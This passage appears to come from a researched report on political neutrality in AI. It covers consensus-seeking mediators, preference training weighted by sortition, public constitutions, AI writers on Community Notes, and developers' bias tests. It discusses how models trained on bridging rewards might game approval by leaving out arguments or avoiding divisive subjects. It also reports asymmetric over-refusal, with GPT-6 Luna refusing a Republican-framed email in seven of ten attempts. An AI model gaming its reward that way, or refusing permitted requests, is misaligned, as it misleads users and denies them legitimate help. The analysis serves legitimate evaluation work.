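Tessler and colleagues measured division by the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a policy and the share that disagreed, so a larger gap meant less division. In a group of five, a three-to-two split is a gap of 20 percentage points and a four-to-one split is a gap of 60. The average gap grew by about eight points after people used the machine. One person changing sides usually moves the gap by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one switch in every five discussions. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

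In a control experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and the groups were no less divided afterwards. But views also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so private mediation may work whether a person or a machine does it.

The initial majority grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%. These shifts in opinion complicate the use of approval as a measure. Someone who approves of a statement after an hour of this process may do so partly because their opinion has changed, and a one-off rating of a chatbot's answer can't separate approval from a change of opinion.

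The researchers measured the minority's influence by converting each opinion and statement into a list of numbers and placing it on a line from agreement with the policy to disagreement. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in determining the group statement's position on that line. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism seems to have moved the statements closer to the minority's views.

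This evidence is reassuring but rough, because people's places on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in the positions they reported. Chooi and colleagues also point out that the minority's influence is an average over many experiments, which doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. They proposed the proportional veto core, which gives every group a guarantee in proportion to its size, partly as a voting rule for this machine.

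The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. They discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly sessions. On five of the questions, opinions in separate groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions shifted more weakly towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net-zero emissions. Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

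When separate groups all shift their views in the same direction, either the arguments have persuaded people or the machine has a slant. To check for a slant, Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups that saw more statements favouring a policy moved further towards it, and found no reliable relationship. Their test compares groups with one another, so it could miss a slant that all the statements shared.

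### Objections to aiming for consensus

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms of the Habermas Machine. Volpe (2025) argues that the machine misapplies Habermas's theory. Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discourse, not as a goal to steer discussion towards. On this reading, optimising for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to each other. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the target, the training data and the voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) add that such technical fixes take the politics out of public decisions.

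Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a group statement need not express a single view and that people may endorse one because it fairly describes a settled disagreement. This is possible, but they asked people whether they personally agreed with the statement, so the ratings can't show how often people endorsed a fair account of views they rejected. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the machine describe where a group disagrees. That would answer part of Volpe's objection, but a system that selects statements by predicted agreement might then rank the most candid descriptions low.

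Another complaint is that the participants never meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. In their 2026 essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, Tessler and others concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, but argue that it frees people from social pressure. They argue that experiments should test whether agreement lasts without personal contact.

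The same essay points out that the simulated election is only as fair as the predictions that serve as its votes, a problem that matters more for language models in general. If the reward model wrongly predicts the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, their votes will be wrong, and an impartial counting rule can't correct them. The essay suggests showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. In the 2024 experiments, people ranked the leading statements themselves, but they couldn't vote for statements that the predictions had already eliminated.

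A further difficulty is that optimising for endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements, as Tessler and others acknowledge. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. This keeps each step small enough for people to check, but it can distort the result. If only the majority's view survived each stage, a position held by 216 of the 1,000 people could win if six supporters sat at each of six tables in each of six ten-table clusters. Random seating makes this very unlikely, but it also leaves an evenly spread minority of 30% outnumbered at most tables. That minority's influence would depend on how faithfully each table's statement recorded dissent.

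### Changing whose ratings count

Unlike a consensus statement, which is written for specific people, a general assistant usually has one set of trained behaviours for everyone, so researchers have also tried changing how much each group contributes to training. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits separate reward models to groups with different preferences, then trains the language model to help the group that fares worst.

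Training with maximin requires choosing whether to take the minimum on each question or after averaging over all questions. Suppose a model argues side L's case on half of all questions and side R's on the other half. Both sides are equally satisfied on average, so taking the minimum after averaging would reveal no unfairness, while taking it on each question would penalise every answer. Grok's default answers in PARETO are a mild example, since their slants on individual issues cancelled out.

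Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, changed the mix of raters but kept the usual way of combining their preferences. Sortition is the selection of a panel by lottery, as in a citizens' assembly. They started with PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,394 people from many countries had scored chatbots' replies and described themselves. From these people they drew panels of 145 by lottery, each roughly matching American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The lottery gave people in scarce categories the best chance of selection that the quotas allowed.

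They used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" method trains a model only on the preferences of one panel that the lottery selected. The "soft panel" method uses everyone's preferences but weights each rater by his chance of selection. If $\pi_i$ is that chance, $k$ is the size of the panel and $L_i(\theta)$ is the average training penalty on rater $i$'s comparisons for a model with parameters $\theta$, then

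$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}(\theta)\big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\pi_i L_i(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}(\theta)$$

The soft method therefore has the same target as the hard method averaged over all the panels that might have come up.

Suppose the developer of the carbon tax model wanted a panel of 40 with equal numbers from each side. Each of the 60 raters on side L would have a one in three chance of selection, and each of the 40 on side R a one in two chance. Weighted by these chances, each side counts as 20 people, and C wins, as it does whenever the two sides supply equal numbers. If the developer instead wanted the panel to match a country where 70% favour the tax, A would win with 0.69. Sortition corrects an unrepresentative group of raters, but their preferences are still pooled, so a large enough majority still determines the winner.

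Sana and colleagues trained versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model, on four sets of preferences. One of these, US-Rep, was a subset of the PRISM dataset that its makers had already marked as representative of Americans. Sana and colleagues compared the models using 75 principles written by a separate panel of Americans. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed that principle.

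| Model | Raters | Comparisons | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 1st |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2nd |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750, weighted | 3rd |
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 4th |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 5th |

The hard panel's model beat the model trained on all of PRISM in 62% of comparisons, while the soft panel's model did so in only 52%. The order was the same for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

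Representativeness probably doesn't explain most of this. The hard and soft methods have the same target on average, so the hard panel's much larger advantage must come partly from something else. The lottery may have happened to select an unusually good panel. Repetition may also have helped. All four models received the same number of training updates, so the hard panel's model went through its few comparisons about 20 times, while the model trained on all of PRISM went through its data twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the two leading models for fewer steps and found the same order with slightly smaller gaps, which makes repetition a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it. None of the five models they compared was trained on 145 randomly chosen raters, which would have been a useful control.

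The soft panel's small advantage of two points over an even split is also hard to interpret. The method gives raters with the same weight the same total influence, however many comparisons they made, while the baseline counts every comparison equally. This difference could account for some of the gain.

The panel has more basic limitations for political questions. Its quotas did not include party or ideology, so it could match the country's mix of ages and education levels and still lean heavily to one political side. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. A language model judged the answers, and nobody asked conservatives and liberals whether they approved of them.

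In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and from conservatives. Conservatives rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, but the model trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points better for emotional awareness than the one trained on conservatives' ratings.

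So a developer who recruits from one side should expect a measurably different model. But people on the same side also disagreed considerably with one another, which an average for each side hides. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, liberals' ratings of toxicity agreed with one another at 0.39 and conservatives' at 0.33.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement about the same answer. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on only the majority's rating. This fits the theoretical argument against discarding minority preferences, but keeping all the ratings may also give the model more data to learn from. With about three ratings per answer, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the minority's views.

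### Asking the public for rules

A developer can also ask people to agree on written rules instead of rating answers. Constitutional AI is a training method that guides a model's behaviour with a list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic usually chooses the principles for its own models, but in 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on Collective Constitutional AI, a version that took its principles from the public.

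Sana and colleagues describe a project that recruited about 1,000 American adults who were broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The result was a constitution of 75 clauses, which Sana and colleagues used to compare their models.

Reducing so many proposals to 75 clauses means dropping or merging most of them, and the selection method determines what happens to the contentious ones. A simple majority can adopt a rule that a large minority hates. Polis's score multiplies support across groups, so a rule that one group backs and another rejects will usually rank low. A constitution chosen this way has broader support but gives less guidance on the questions where people most need a rule.

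People can also agree on a rule but disagree about what it requires. Both sides of the carbon tax debate might vote for a clause telling the model to be balanced, yet some PARETO participants complained that the balanced answers were one-sided. A person or a model still has to decide whether a given answer follows the rule, and in the sortition experiment GPT-5.2 made that decision 15,000 times.

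Ali and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI for bypassing disagreement by fixing its principles in advance. Public voting only partly addresses this criticism, because disagreement then affects which rules are chosen but not how they are applied. A more complete test would have people on each side rate the answers of a model trained on the rules they had chosen.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme paid ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to influence AI, and OpenAI continued in 2025 with work on what it called collective alignment. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the 2023 programme after interviewing some of the teams. They argue that the projects shared largely unstated assumptions, and that developers should consider other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. They quote a participant who advised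 someone deciding about a pregnancy to find help from people "who will not push you into anything". Advice for a particular person's situation can contain more than a vote for or against a general rule.

### What simulated raters can replace

All the systems that train on ratings rely on predictions of how people would judge a text. Some researchers want to extend this and have AI deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives for this purpose, because AI mediators save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

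Some evidence suggests that models can predict a person's political preferences from their other choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models learned from some of these choices and predicted others better than a rule that assumed left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of choices also gave a closer estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

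This supports using simulated raters to fill gaps in data from real raters, but not to replace them, because the models were trained on actual choices about the same 67 policies. Similarly, when Tessler and colleagues compared reward models, their small, dated model trained on participants' rankings did better than a much larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, that was given a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliable predictions of OvertonScores also suggest that a capable model can wrongly predict how people will react.

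Simulated raters are most useful for narrowing down a long list of statements. No group would read 16 statements, rank them and wait for 16 more, and Tessler and others report that the simulated election increased the statements' popularity more than any other part of the Habermas Machine. But selecting the statement with the highest predicted approval tends to select the largest overestimate. Suppose 16 statements are equally good, and the errors in their predicted approval are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The winner's predicted approval will be about 0.18 too high on average. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, and training a model involves far more than 16. Researchers can detect the overestimate only by collecting new ratings from people.

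Predictions also go out of date when people change their minds, as many did while using the Habermas Machine. A predictor trained mostly on one kind of person may also be wrong about others without any visible sign. Such errors are especially harmful under maximin, where a single side's score decides the result.

Bakker, Tessler, Sana and Ali, with their colleagues, all trained models on the judgments of people who disagreed, but none trained a general assistant to win approval from opposing political sides. PARETO's ratings could provide a starting point, although they don't suit the usual training on pairs of answers because no participant rated two answers on the same issue. A developer would need to predict each side's approval directly and apply a bridging rule to the predictions, which would be noisy because each answer has so few ratings. The developer would also have to keep collecting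 ratings from both sides as the assistant's answers changed, and test the finished assistant on people whose ratings weren't used to train it.

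## Evidence from Community Notes and social media feeds

Community Notes is the largest running test of a bridging rule. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes in *Two Fault Lines*, about a thousand times as many ratings as PARETO contains. More than a million volunteers rate the notes, and their ratings decide which notes the public sees. X has also let language models write notes since September 2025, so the programme now shows how models fare when their notes need approval from people who usually disagree.

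### From draft to display

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with links to sources, and other contributors rate it. If the note's intercept is high enough, everyone sees it under the post. Notes that the program neither displays nor rejects stay in a queue marked "needs more ratings".

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) help to run the current Community Notes system at SpaceXAI and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear, and 54% of the notes in the queue in June 2026 had fewer. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar programmes.

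In the first pilot, in January 2021, a note needed 84% of its raters to find it helpful, and there was no bridging rule. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall testing several other algorithms on the pilot's data and choosing bridging because it performed best and was hard to manipulate. Wojcik and colleagues then surveyed people of different political affiliations, who were more likely to find notes helpful when they were selected with bridging than when they were selected by a rule without it.

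Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, argues that the rule also selects for accuracy, because people who have often disagreed tend to agree only on notes that are very accurate. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, summarised by Miller and colleagues. Its researchers judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but to show that the bridging rule was responsible, we would also need to know how accurate comparable notes were that the rule kept off the site. The study also predates AI note writers.

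### Notes that never appear

Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publicly displayed only 10.85% of notes with at least five ratings, and that the share varied widely by subject. The table shows seven of the ten subjects they examined.

| Subject | Notes | Share displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
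| COVID-19 and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |

They sorted the notes by keyword, which worked best in English and left 79% of notes unclassified, so these figures are rough. The other three subjects were cryptocurrency, guns and climate. If we count every subject except scams, cryptocurrency and technology as politically contested, contested subjects make up 74% of the classified notes but only about 47% of the classified notes that X displayed. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme, says the vast majority of what people see in Community Notes concerns very controversial topics. His claim could still be true if measured by views, since a few political notes may reach huge audiences.

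A low display rate may be appropriate. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes lean the same way as their authors, so many notes about elections may not merit display. Coleman also defends showing nothing when opposing raters can't agree. In his view, a correct note that people regard as biased won't inform them and may reduce their trust in other notes.

But showing no note can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), who found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If notes often appear on scams but rarely on false claims about elections, readers may assume that an election post without a note is true.

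The program may also oversimplify what divides raters. It places them all along one dimension, and the early data gave little reason to add a second. With far more ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second dimension reduced the typical error in predicting unseen ratings from 0.309 to 0.290, while adding a third reduced it by less than 0.001. They interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, mainly because notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest along it.

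Notes that provoke more of this second kind of disagreement are much less likely to be displayed. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political division among raters, X displayed 72% of those with the least disagreement on the second dimension and 12% of those with the most. Adding the dimension to the model wouldn't by itself get these notes displayed, because their helpfulness scores are low either way. It would show that people at one end of the dimension support them, and someone would then have to decide whether a note needs approval from both ends.

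### Controversial topics in a feed

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (2024), Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied a bridging-based ranking to 70 million URLs shared on Facebook. They found that a simple version can raise the quality of the websites near the top, but can also push down links about controversial topics.

Suppose, for example, that a feed has room for ten links and ranks them by maximin. Ten recipes each have an approval score of 0.80 on both sides. A fair article about immigration scores 0.55 on one side and 0.60 on the other, and a partisan article scores 0.90 and 0.15. The rule correctly ranks the fair article above the partisan one, but the recipes fill the feed and neither article appears. Even the best article on immigration can't match a recipe's approval, so ranking all subjects together penalises it for its subject.

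Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to account for topics if a platform wants to keep them represented. For example, the platform could reserve two of the ten places for immigration and rank articles on immigration only against one another. The fair article would then take the first of those places. The platform would have to decide what counts as a topic and how much space each one deserves, and people on opposing sides may disagree about both. Some voters consider immigration the country's most important issue, while others think the news already covers it too much.

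### Training on the community's ratings

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, propose training note-writing models by a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It resembles RLHF, but the reward is a note's expected intercept, calculated from the ratings that a reward model predicts for different types of user.

The proposal doesn't specify which simulated users to include or how many, and this choice can affect which answer training favours. Suppose a developer applies the method to the carbon tax answers with five simulated raters from each side. Under the same assumptions as the earlier hand calculation, the balanced answer C, with approval of 0.60 from everyone, gets an intercept of 0.42. Answer A, which argues for the tax and has approval of 0.90 from one side and 0.20 from the other, gets 0.37. If A's scores rose to 1.00 and 0.25, its intercept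 would be 0.45, and training would favour it over C.

This happens because the viewpoint terms cancel out when the two sides have equal numbers, leaving the intercept as little more than the average rating minus a constant. The intercept corrects for a lopsided group of raters, but it doesn't protect the less satisfied side as maximin does. A developer who wanted that protection would have to add it to the reward.

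Besides a bland, uniform style, Li and colleagues named several other risks of letting models write notes and training them on the ratings.

- **Persuasive but inaccurate notes.** If raters can't always spot errors, training may produce notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. A more capable model could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.
- **Overloaded raters.** Models can write far more notes than volunteers can judge.
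- **Fewer human writers.** People may lose interest if models produce most of the notes.

They suggested that one AI system could attack a note and another defend it to help raters catch errors, and that the platform could reuse approved notes on similar posts to save raters' time. They insisted that only humans should rate notes, so a model could propose a note but people would decide whether it appeared.

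### AI writers judged by human raters

X kept human raters in control when it let AI accounts write Community Notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the American think tank R Street Institute, covers the 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote in the first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. On political subjects, it displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes.

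However, the AI and human notes were often on different posts. X gives AI writers lists of posts that users have flagged or questioned, while people can write about any post. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months within the same period and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. That human rate is about twice the 8.9% that R Street found for human notes in general, which suggests that much of the AI writers' apparent advantage comes from the posts they work on.

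Li and Bakker's AI writer was at a disadvantage because its notes usually arrived late. It received a post only after enough users had flagged it, and its notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. To reduce this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, but the difference in how many would have qualified for display was not statistically significant.

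The improvement in ratings differed by political side. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the centre and on the left rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, after adjustment for differences between individual notes and raters. Raters on the right rated them only about 0.01 higher. A developer who looked only at average ratings would see a clear improvement and miss how small it was among raters on the right.

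Li and Bakker used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write these notes, with instructions to look for sources across the political spectrum. They trained neither model. A separate model, which X had trained on the outcomes of past notes and the reasons raters gave for their ratings, then screened the drafts. Prompting combined with this kind of screening can therefore produce notes that get good ratings. Any test of the training proposal should compare the trained model with a well-prompted one that uses the same screening.

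R Street also reports a success rate of 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes, measured as the share of notes with a final verdict that were displayed. This rate excludes notes that lacked ratings and notes that X blocked because their support was one-sided, even though the blocked notes failed the bridging test.

According to R Street, 71.5% of AI notes were still in the queue, and 7,040 of these needed more ratings. That leaves about 15,500 that X had blocked, nearly half of all AI notes. Counting those as failures instead of leaving them out would cut the success rate from 88.8% to about 26%. R Street made this breakdown only for AI writers, so we can't correct the human figure.

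R Street could not determine which models most of the accounts used or how developers had trained those models. Its results therefore show how AI notes fare under a bridging rule, but not whether training on the ratings helps.

When raters marked an AI note unhelpful, 50.6% said that the post didn't need a note, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Better wording won't fix this weakness. Raters were less likely to call AI notes biased or speculative. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker saw the same pattern with their writer. Neither study checked whether the notes were true, so their results don't show whether AI writers have become persuasive at the expense of accuracy.

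### A writer trained on past notes

SpaceXAI has come closest to trying the proposal. Miller and colleagues describe its Community Writer, which drafts notes with two models. Grok 4.20 works from a detailed prompt, and CN Grok is a version of Grok that the company trained further on Community Notes data, including what people had previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues don't disclose the training method or the reward, so the company may not have used the expected intercept to train CN Grok.

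In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while using only 22% of raters' judgments. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with helping to raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86% since they were introduced.

We can't tell how much of this came from training CN Grok, because several other programs affect which notes are submitted and kept. One predicts which posts will end up with a displayed note, and the writer skips many of the rest. Others reject weak drafts. Another uses incoming ratings to delete notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. The largest of the writer's feeds received 682,889 posts over four weeks. The models drafted notes for about 77,000 of them, the filters let through notes on 8,981, and notes on 946 eventually appeared.

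It should be possible to compare CN Grok and Grok 4.20 directly, because when both models produced an acceptable note, the system submitted CN Grok's and, on a random 10% of posts, Grok 4.20's as well. But Miller and colleagues report results only for the Community Writer as a whole. Outsiders would find it hard to run the experiment, because X prohibits the use of its content to train foundation or frontier models.

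The filters seem to have saved raters' time. Someone who rated a Community Writer note had a 29% chance of contributing to a note that appeared, compared with 17% for notes by the programme's top-rated writers. But the system achieves this partly by skipping posts on which a note is unlikely to succeed, and those probably include many of the most divisive ones.

### Whether a trained model would avoid disputes

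The Facebook result doesn't mean that a chatbot trained with a bridging rule would avoid controversial questions, because the user chooses the question and training compares different answers to it. Suppose the best answer about abortion scores 0.55 and a typical one 0.30, while the best answer about cooking scores 0.80 and a typical one 0.55. The gap is 0.25 in both cases, so training rewards better answers about abortion as much as better answers about cooking. Comparing answers to the same question has much the same effect as ranking articles within a topic.

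The model could still learn to avoid the dispute within its answer. A good balanced answer on the carbon tax includes a strong argument that side R dislikes and another that side L dislikes. If leaving out both raised approval from 0.60 to 0.63 on each side, every bridging rule would rank the weaker answer higher. Over many rounds of training, such small gains could lead the model to write uninformative answers that no one would object to.

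People's reactions to notes give some reason to doubt this. When Baxter and colleagues showed early designs to hundreds of people across the political spectrum, people consistently liked notes that gave sources and dealt with the details of a post. As an example of a note that wins agreement on a polarising subject, Baxter describes one pointing out that a video of a bombing is two years old. Raters on both sides can see that a vague note would be useless there. There is rarely such a fact to cite on questions about values, so raters may be more forgiving of a vague answer about the carbon tax than of a vague note about a video.

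The risk is greater when the model can choose its subjects, as AI note writers can. X lets a writer submit more notes per day if it has a higher score, which is the number of its past notes displayed minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. A writer with a score of 20% may submit up to 500 notes a day, and one with 10% may submit 50. If we treat the display rates in the table as scores, a writer that covered only scams could submit the full 500, while one that covered only immigration could submit about 27. These figures are rough, because the table counts notes differently and ignores unhelpful ratings. Still, a developer who wants to publish as many notes as possible has a strong reason to avoid immigration.

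R Street's figures show that AI writers still write about politics, though sometimes they shouldn't write a note. Li and Bakker's writer wrote no notes on 29% of the posts it retrieved because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and raters still thought that many of its notes were unnecessary. But a reward based on displayed notes discourages both a note on an obvious joke, which nobody needs, and a note on a false claim about immigration, which readers may need but opposing raters won't both approve.

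Li and colleagues proposed using the predicted intercept as the reward, which would help with part of this problem. If the reward depended only on whether a note appeared, most attempts at notes on immigration would get no reward, and the model would have little to learn from. The intercept can still distinguish a fairly good note from a bad one when neither would appear. But this reward wouldn't stop the model from declining to write if declining carried no penalty.

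A developer could check for avoidance by asking the model the same divisive questions before and after training. People on each side would list the main arguments they expected to see, and the developer would count how many of these each answer included and how often the model declined to answer. If approval rose while the number of arguments fell, the model would be gaining approval by leaving arguments out.

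## Neutrality tests used by developers, journalists and governments

Asking people on both sides of every issue to rate a model's answers is slow and expensive. The neutrality tests that AI companies publish use a language model as the judge instead. Journalists and academics have run their own tests, in which a reporter or another language model decides what counts as left, right or balanced.

### Anthropic's mirrored requests

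Anthropic has reported on political bias in its models since February 2025. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the four-step automated test the company released that November.

1. Anthropic writes two requests on the same contested topic from opposing political perspectives. On the carbon tax, one might ask for a persuasive essay in favour and the other for an essay against. The full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with nine types of task that include essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.
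2. The model answers each request separately, with no follow-up questions.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both answers and grades them on three criteria: whether they are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence (even-handedness), whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused.
4. Anthropic averages each criterion over all the pairs and treats even-handedness as the main result.

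A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for the tax and a few bullet points against it would score badly on even-handedness.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The comparison may slightly favour the Claude models, because Anthropic ran them with their system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation), which included instructions to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can change the results appreciably.

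An even-handed model by this measure need not write balanced answers. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% although only 35% of its answers acknowledged an opposing view, and Gemini, the top scorer, was not among the four models that did so most often. A model can pass by writing a good case for the carbon tax when a user requests one and an equally good case against it when another user requests that. This is useful to people who want help with an essay, but it is weak evidence about what the model tells someone who simply asks whether the country should adopt the tax. (Some of the requests, such as those asking whether the model would support a policy, come closer to that situation.)

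To check the grader, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, since two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82%. Consistency is also a doubtful advantage here, because if the human graders disagreed due to their different political views, a bridging rule would use that disagreement, which is lost with a single automated grader.

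The two companies' models also applied the criterion differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that their scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

Anthropic's scores have since risen. In April 2026 it reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*. On 14 October it reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The editorial found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the new figure. If the October test used 1,350 pairs, as the original did, 99% would mean about 14 failures,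 which leaves little room to distinguish between Claude models.

The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 mirrored pairs on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with graders from outside Anthropic. They judged 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed, which is compatible with a true rate from 82% to 100%. Mirrored requests are good at detecting unequal refusals. In the same exercise, GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in seven of ten attempts and the Democratic version in one of ten.

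### OpenAI's five faults and Meta's aims

OpenAI grades answers one at a time. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. GPT-5 grades the answers and penalises five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
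- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one legitimate viewpoint at the expense of others when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason.

OpenAI's bias scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. Among older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard don't score zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI published results only for its own models.

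OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those about subjects such as cooking and computer code, show signs of political bias. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude concern politics, public policy or social issues, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). If ChatGPT's share is similar, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than 0.2% of its political answers show bias. This is a very low rate, but OpenAI wrote the standard and used its own model to apply it.

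Meta has published less about its approach. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted to remove bias from its models and enable Llama to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compared the leading companies' election policies before the 2026 midterms and found nothing specific to Meta's assistant or to Muse Spark, Llama 4's successor.

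Llama's 66% in Anthropic's test suggests that Meta fell well short of its aim. In PARETO, however, each side approved of Llama's default answers about as much as of GPT's. One explanation is that Llama treats the two sides unevenly when asked to argue a case but answers ordinary questions about as well as other models.

### The Washington Post's thirty-word answers

The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026 with questions from the perceived-slant study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The Post told each model to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked phrases that supported left- or right-leaning positions and recorded whether each answer contained one kind or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

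The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (from the right-wing social network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the rest. These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would make the gap between Claude and Grok a single answer.

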